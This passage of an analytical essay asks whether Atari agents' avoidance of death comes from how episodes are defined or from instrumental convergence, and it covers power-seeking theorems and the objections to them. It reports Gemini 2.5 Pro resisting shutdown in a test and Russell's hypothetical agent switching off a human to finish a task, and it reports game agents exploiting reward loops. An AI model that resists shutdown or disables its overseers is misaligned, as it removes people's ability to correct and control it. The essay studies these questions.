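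The archive may have encouraged these sacrifices too. For this game, it sorted situations by level, room, position in the room and the keys the agent held. It did not sort them by lives left, so arriving on the last life counted the same as arriving with several in reserve. A shorter route to a known situation could replace the old one, so a route that saved time by dying could replace a safer one. The network would then earn rewards for following it.

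The lost lives mattered later because the ALE's version of Montezuma's Revenge has a bug that stops the player from moving on to the next level during the last life. The agent often reached the treasure room, where a level ends, with no lives in reserve. It had saved a few seconds early on but missed every later level, and its learning target gave almost no weight to a loss so far in the future.

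Ecoffet and colleagues ended the episode at the first death, for this agent and this game only, to avoid the bug without making the game easier. Most versions of life-loss termination let the agent continue with its remaining lives, but here it must have started a new game after every death, because otherwise it would eventually have reached its last life again. With this change, the agent averaged 97,728 points. The researchers did not publish a score from before the change, so its effect on performance is unknown.

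Another agent from the same work played for far longer without life-loss termination. Go-Explore first searched for high-scoring routes by saving and restoring the emulator's state, using the same kind of description of rooms and keys. The researchers then trained a network on recordings of these routes. The network began near the end of a recorded game and, once it could match the recorded score from there, started from earlier and earlier points.

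During training, episodes ended when the agents lost all their lives, and the discount factor was 0.999. The agents averaged 1,731,645 points under the usual limit of 400,000 frames per game. When the researchers removed the limit, one agent frequently scored over 40 million points after 12.5 million frames, or about 58 hours of continuous play. Playing for that long is more direct evidence of survival than R2D2's scores.

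The longer horizon may explain part of the difference between the two agents. With a discount factor of 0.999, a reward one minute away keeps 41% of its value, so the agent can learn that losing a life now will leave it with one fewer later. But the second agent also learned from successful recordings, and the researchers did not test the discount factor separately.

### Dying for points in Q\*bert

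In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) described an agent that gave up lives for points. They trained it with an evolution strategy, which does not estimate values. In each round, the program makes 798 copies of a network, each with small random changes, and lets each copy play a game. It then moves the network towards a weighted average of the 50 highest-scoring copies.

The researchers let each episode run through all the agent's lives so that it could learn strategies that span several of them. They did not clip rewards, and the method does not discount them. The agent learned from the full game score, up to a limit of 25,000 steps per episode.

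In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms while being chased by enemies. One agent collected some points at the start and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it and jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for a new one, so it kept repeating the cycle.

This agent lost lives constantly but still postponed game over, so counting its deaths and measuring the length of its games would lead to opposite conclusions about how carefully it played.

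Ending the episode at each lost life would have made the cycle much harder to learn, because the new life would not have added to the value of the fatal jump. Reward clipping would have weakened the incentive further.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues also found deaths that brought the agent no benefit. In Seaquest, most runs of the evolution strategies they tested produced agents that dived to the bottom and shot left and right until they ran out of oxygen. The three main runs of their own method averaged between 947 and 2,850 points after the full training time. In Alien, one agent learned to pick up an item that made it invincible and then attack enemies where they appeared, but it could not tell when the invincibility ended.

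The Seaquest agent had an incentive to surface, because it was trained on its score for the whole game and running out of oxygen shortened the game. Chrabaszcz and colleagues think it was stuck on diving and shooting, which already scored far more than random play and needed no complex behaviour. Surfacing in time takes a series of well-timed moves, which a small random change to the network would seldom produce.

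### What decides whether an agent guards its lives

The agents were trained with different weights on rewards far in the future. The table compares the weight of a reward one minute away, which is 900 decisions at 15 per second. Training episodes ended at game over for every agent, though Ecoffet and colleagues later changed this for policy-based Go-Explore.

| Agent | Game | Discount factor | Weight of a reward one minute away | What happened |
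|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-based Go-Explore | Montezuma's Revenge | 0.99 | 0.0001 | Gave up lives to save time |
| BTR | Seaquest | 0.997 | 0.07 | Averaged 428,263 points |
| Go-Explore trained on recordings | Montezuma's Revenge | 0.999 | 0.41 | Played for about 58 hours |
| Evolution strategy | Q\*bert | None | 1 | Traded lives for points and new lives |
| Evolution strategy | Seaquest | None | 1 | Ran out of oxygen |

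An agent with a short horizon can still learn to avoid death if the harm comes quickly. At a discount factor of 0.99, a two-second pause in scoring is enough. For a curious agent, returning to a familiar opening screen is also enough. In Montezuma's Revenge, rewards are so rare that a pause matters little, and the agent could even reach its next reward sooner by dying. The main disadvantage of dying came at the end of the level, too far away to affect what the agent learned.

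A longer horizon makes an agent take later losses into account, but an agent that maximises its score still has no reason to protect a life unless doing so brings more points. In Q\*bert, the evolution strategy counted points from the whole game equally, and the agent still jumped off the pyramid because each death earned it another life.

In Seaquest, running out of oxygen ended the agent's game early, and the agent never learned to surface during training. Adding a terminal flag at each lost life would not necessarily solve this problem. The flag can make a fatal action look worse, but the agent must still discover that it can surface.

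## How much of the death aversion was built in?

A game agent's death aversion can come from four sources, including life-loss termination. The table lists who chose each source and the expected effect of removing it.

| Source | Who chose it | How to remove it | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-loss termination | The researcher | End episodes only at game over | Losing a spare life costs only what the game itself takes away |
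| A value of zero after game over | The researcher, by dividing play into episodes | Keep the value of the next game's first screen in the target | Losing the last life costs only the way back to the same point |
| Positive rewards, and the time or progress lost at a death | The game's designer | Make all rewards negative, or resume play at once in the same place | Dying becomes attractive, or costs almost nothing |
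| Avoidance learned from the score alone | Nobody; it comes from the agent's learning | Make the agent care only about its next reward | The agent ignores any loss that comes later |

R2D2's Seaquest score suggests that some aversion to death remains even when losing a life doesn't end the training episode. However, policy-based Go-Explore, also trained without life-loss termination, readily sacrificed lives in Montezuma's Revenge.

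Burda and colleagues also stopped fixing the return after game over at zero, and their curiosity-driven agents still avoided running out of lives. In imitation learning, however, replacing the fixed zero with a learned reward eliminates the bias towards prolonging an episode or cutting it short, according to *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021).

Martin and colleagues proved that the sign of the rewards can make an ideal agent seek death instead of avoiding it. Kostrikov and colleagues describe a practical case in imitation learning, where the reward formula can produce positive or negative rewards. Early in training, the discriminator easily tells the agent's actions from the expert's, so the rewards tend to be negative, and agents commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

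An agent that learns to avoid death from the score alone is discovering a penalty that the game's designer put there, so this avoidance is not really a separate cause. The learning can also fail. In Seaquest, agents trained with evolution strategies ran out of oxygen because they never learned to surface, even though they had a reason to.

### How large each share is

In the earlier worked example, an agent earns 0.05 points per decision and loses two seconds of scoring at each death. We can use it to estimate roughly how much of the death aversion was built in. Suppose the game has five lives and the discount factor is 0.99. We can then add up the discounted return the agent loses at each of the five deaths, measured at the moment of that death.

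With life-loss termination, the penalty is 5 points per death, or 25 in total. With game-over termination, it is 1.30 for each of the first four deaths and 5 for the last, or 10.2 in total. If the researcher also stops setting the value after game over to zero, and a new game takes two seconds to start, the penalty is 1.30 for each of the five deaths, or 6.5 in total. The table divides the 25 points accordingly and repeats the calculation for a game in which each death stops scoring for 13 seconds.

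| What a death takes away | Share from lost time | Share from the zero after game over | Share from life-loss termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds of scoring | 26.0% | 14.8% | 59.2% |
| 13 seconds of scoring | 86.6% | 2.7% | 10.7% |

The rule accounts for more than half of the aversion in one game and about a tenth in the other. These figures are for an agent with perfect value estimates that would otherwise stay alive. They leave out that losing a spare life brings game over closer, which matters little at this discount factor.

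### The argument that the behaviour is an artefact

One side of the dispute holds that apparent survival behaviour in game agents comes from how researchers defined episodes, so it is no evidence that capable agents seek to survive. The argument has four steps:

1. A trained agent avoids death because its learning targets give a low value to whatever follows.
2. Researchers produced that low value by ending the episode while the game went on.
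3. Under other choices, the same kind of agent would be indifferent to death or would seek it.
4. The avoidance is therefore evidence about the training set-up and not about capable agents in general.

The first step is close to true by definition for an agent that learns values. The second is right about most of what the agent loses in the two-second example. Kostrikov and colleagues' Hopper robot supports the second step, since the robot learned to stay upright only because falling stopped its rewards. But the second step does not apply to R2D2 or to Burda and colleagues' agents, which had no flag on lost lives.

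The third step has the best evidence. Agents have given up lives to save time in Montezuma's Revenge and to gain points in Q\*bert. But these findings are also consistent with the other side of the dispute, because they show agents following their incentives, and most games give agents an incentive to stay alive.

If a researcher trains an agent with a rule that sets the value of everything after a lost life to zero, the agent's caution cannot show that it would have become cautious without the rule. This removes one piece of evidence that agents seek survival, but it isn't evidence that capable agents will be indifferent to being stopped.

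Sceptics of AI survival drives usually argue from biology instead of from games. LeCun (2019) argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* that AI never needed to evolve, so it has no survival instinct and no resulting urge to dominate others. An article on the website Human Progress similarly argues that people who fear AI self-preservation treat AI too much like an evolved organism, when the goals of a properly designed system are conditional and externally controlled.

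Atari agents fit part of this view. They did not evolve, and nothing suggests that they value survival for its own sake. However, some of them avoid death, so an agent can do so without an evolved instinct. Choosing an agent's reward also does not give people full control over its behaviour, since the person who chose the Q\*bert agent's reward did not intend the agent to jump off the pyramid.

### The argument that the incentive was already there

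The other side holds that the flag only sharpens an incentive that exists without it:

1. A stopped agent earns no more reward.
2. Most goals take time to reach, or pay more the longer the agent keeps going.
3. An agent that pursues such a goal well will therefore avoid being stopped, even if it places no value on survival itself.
4. Life-loss termination applies to every life a cost that game over already imposes on the last one.

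This is an example of the instrumental convergence thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in 2012. It holds that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates it with a line from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

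Russell gave a fuller version in a 2019 exchange with LeCun and others, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* and quoted in the post *Fetch The Coffee!*. In his example, an agent gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human may switch it off on the way, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell says the best policy is to press the button, however small the chance of being switched off, even though the agent has no built-in survival instinct.

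That is correct if pressing the button has no downside. Suppose instead that pressing it takes one extra step and the discount factor is 0.99. The coffee is worth 1% less to an agent that presses the button, so pressing is better only if the chance of otherwise being switched off is above 1%. The incentive to survive is limited, and the agent weighs it against everything else that affects its reward.

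The fourth step is the weakest. In the two-second example, most of the penalty that the flag adds for losing a spare life does not exist in the game. In Q\*bert, the flag would have turned a death with a net gain into one with a net loss. The word "sharpens" is fair only where dying was already a bad move.

### Pac-Man without the score

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the incentive argument into theorems. They keep the rules of an environment fixed and ask which actions are best under most possible rewards. Their Pac-Man example has the usual maze and ghosts, but the reward could be for anything, such as sitting in one particular corner.

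They define the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well the best policy can do from there:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the best policy's return from state s. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as the discount factor approaches 1.

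Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A game-over screen that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. If the agent can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, the power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. With 99 places to choose from and a discount factor near 1, the power is close to 0.99. The more options the agent has, the more likely one of them suits its goal, whatever the goal is.

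Turner and colleagues also define "most" exactly. For any reward function, they consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. An action tends to be optimal if it is better than the alternative in at least as many shuffles as it is worse. For example, an agent might end up in one of three places, game over or two spots where it can stay alive, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1. Game over gets the highest reward in two of the six possible shuffles, and in the other four the best policy stays alive. With 999 spots instead of two, game over would be best in only one in every 1,000 shuffles.

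Turner and colleagues describe a Pac-Man scene in which the player dies by going left and can reach thousands of lasting patterns of play by going any other way. They conclude that policies that maximise average reward tend not to go left, even though most reward functions look nothing like Pac-Man's score. Citing Burda and colleagues, they also give avoiding virtual death in Atari games as an example of an aim that serves several goals, since it helps an agent both finish a game and satisfy its curiosity.

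But the scene treats a ghost's touch as game over, although Pac-Man normally gives the player several lives. This is the same simplification as life-loss termination, made in the rules of the game instead of the learning target.

The result is much weaker for a spare life. Suppose a player with two lives can settle into any of 1,000 patterns before losing the first life, any of 1,000 more after losing it, or game over. If we shuffle the rewards among these 2,001 options, the best one requires keeping the first life in only about half of the shuffles. With three lives, it requires keeping all of them in only about a third. Keeping a life for now never rules out an option, but under most reward functions the best play eventually gives up a spare life. Counting reward functions therefore gives a strong reason to avoid game over but little reason to protect a spare life.

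Other assumptions limit what the theorems imply for real agents:

- The agent sees the complete state of the environment, and its policy is optimal.
- The Pac-Man result concerns average reward over unlimited time, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1, whereas DQN's was 0.99.
- Another of the theorems covers every discount factor but needs symmetries that Turner and colleagues call hard to satisfy.
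- Every shuffle counts equally, although designers try to choose good rewards and some shuffles are more likely than others.

Turner and colleagues state most of these limits, and write that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli accept that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal, and drop the requirement of optimal play. They show that similar tendencies hold for many ways of making decisions that can be redirected towards other outcomes by changing a parameter, such as the reward function.

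### Objections to the theorems

One of the three objections in Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is that the theorems concern avoiding shutdown, while arguments for catastrophic risk require agents that would disempower humanity. Thorstad accepts that power can be useful for many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it by any means. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank. An Atari agent is a poor test of this point because it has only its reward and no scruples that could outweigh it.

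His second objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. But a sensible agent might treat Dreamland much like being shut down, in which case the number of states each option leads to does not predict what agents do.

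Suppose a designer changed Pac-Man so that a dead player could flip forever through 10,000 different game-over pictures. If the live game offered fewer patterns than that, being eaten would be the better choice under most reward functions. An agent trained on points would still avoid ghosts, because the pictures earn nothing. When we know the reward, as we do for Atari agents, we can calculate directly how much reward a death loses, without counting reward functions.

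Thorstad also objects that shuffled rewards do not motivate anyone. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers on paper does not mean he came close to having the swapped values. Likewise, an agent that learned its values from reasonable training may be far from having most of the shuffled rewards. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, noting that designers try to specify good rewards, but they add that rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

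*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that there is some truth in instrumental convergence, but that in many situations none of the agent's options clearly gives it more power than the others, so the thesis does not help predict what the agent will do. One example would be a choice between two routes through a maze that both keep the player alive.

Despite these objections, a conditional form of the incentive argument still holds. If an agent optimises a reward that it can collect only while running, and nothing else in its reward outweighs that, it has a reason to keep running. Whether a particular agent meets this condition depends on its reward, horizon and training, which are also the factors the artefact argument is based on.

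### Is losing a life like being shut down?

When an agent loses a life in Seaquest, the submarine explodes and the program continues. The same neural network controls the next submarine and, after game over, the first submarine of the next game. Losing a life doesn't erase the network's weights, and training on the stored step can make it a slightly better player.

DQN also has no representation of itself. The frames it receives show a submarine, but not the network, the computer it runs on or a switch that could stop it. Anything the agent learns to protect is a pattern on the screen that predicts points. Losing a life is not a death by Martin and colleagues' definition, because the agent keeps receiving observations.

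The event most like a shutdown is the end of the training run, after perhaps 200 million frames. No flag or change on the screen marks it, and the agent cannot learn from it because learning has stopped.

The differences between losing a life in a game and being shut down matter less for the incentive argument than they seem to. To have an incentive to avoid shutdown, Russell's coffee-fetching agent needs only a model in which one state leads to no more reward. It doesn't need feelings about itself or a wish to exist. In that formal sense, a lost life flagged as the end of an episode is identical to a shutdown, since both have a future value of zero.

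A more serious difference between death in a game and permanent shutdown is how an agent can learn about them. A DQN agent learns to avoid death by dying thousands of times and updating its estimates after each death. A system can't learn from its own permanent shutdown, so it would have to predict the consequences from other knowledge, such as what it has read. Game agents therefore show that training can make an agent avoid a state it has often reached, but they give no direct evidence about whether a system would avoid a shutdown it has never experienced.

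A similar dispute has arisen over language models, which do have information about shutdown. In a test environment where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted being shut down, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* traced the behaviour to a misguided attempt to finish what the model took to be its main task. The resistance vanished when the instructions stated that complying with shutdown took priority. The same clarification worked for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

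The post presents this as a simpler explanation than a survival drive, without ruling one out. The explanation also fits the incentive argument, because a model that resists shutdown to finish a task behaves like Russell's coffee-fetcher. A designer can outweigh that incentive by clarifying the instruction, at least in that environment. Changing the terminal flag likewise changes what the Atari agent has reason to protect.

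### The missing experiment

Researchers have compared the scores of agents trained with and without life-loss termination, but not how carefully the agents avoid dying. One reason may be that deaths in these games don't matter to anyone. *Trial without Error* (2017), a paper on preventing accidents during training, says that researchers don't care if their Atari agents die millions of times while learning a game. For its own experiments, it had to define certain events as catastrophes, including any death on the first level of Road Runner.

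One could test this directly by training identical agents with and without the life-loss rule. The version in *Beyond The Rainbow* suits this test best because both agents would play through all their lives and only the learning target would differ. Training a third group without any end signal would show how much of the remaining aversion comes from setting future value to zero after game over.

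The first measurement is deaths per million frames. In the worked example, an agent whose lives last 400 decisions, each followed by a 30-decision pause, dies about 580 times per million frames. If its lives lasted 600 decisions, it would die about 400 times.

A lower death rate could still come from better skill, so the experiment also needs to measure how many points the agent will give up a life for. Researchers could modify Seaquest so that a special object gives a bonus and destroys the submarine. The bonus would vary from one life to the next, and the screen would show its size. The measure is the bonus at which the agent takes the object half the time.

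*Trial without Error* points out that an agent often cannot prevent a bad outcome at the last moment, because the decisive mistake came hundreds of frames earlier. The object should therefore be easy to avoid, so that touching it reflects a choice. Researchers would also have to switch off reward clipping, because clipping would cut every bonus to 1 point, too little to tempt either agent.

The worked example gives predictions to test:

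| Life at stake | Discount factor | Price with the rule off | Price with the rule on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spare life | 0.99 | 1.30 | 5.00 |
| The last life | 0.99 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| A spare life | 0.997 | 1.44 | 16.67 |

If the screen shows how many lives are left, an agent trained without the rule that a lost life ends the episode should give up a spare life for a few points but protect its last one. An agent trained with the rule should need the same number of points to give up either. If the agent trained without the rule also needs about 5 points to give up a spare life, something other than the rule must be making it cautious.

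The choice of games matters as much as the choice of agents. Seaquest, Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert would cover deaths that hurt the agent's score, barely affect it and sometimes raise it. Pong has no lives, so any gap there between the two groups would show how much their results vary by chance. With five runs for each rule in each game, the basic comparison needs 40 training runs. At the speed Toromanoff and colleagues reported in 2019, about a week per game, that would take 40 weeks on one graphics processor or about a month on ten.
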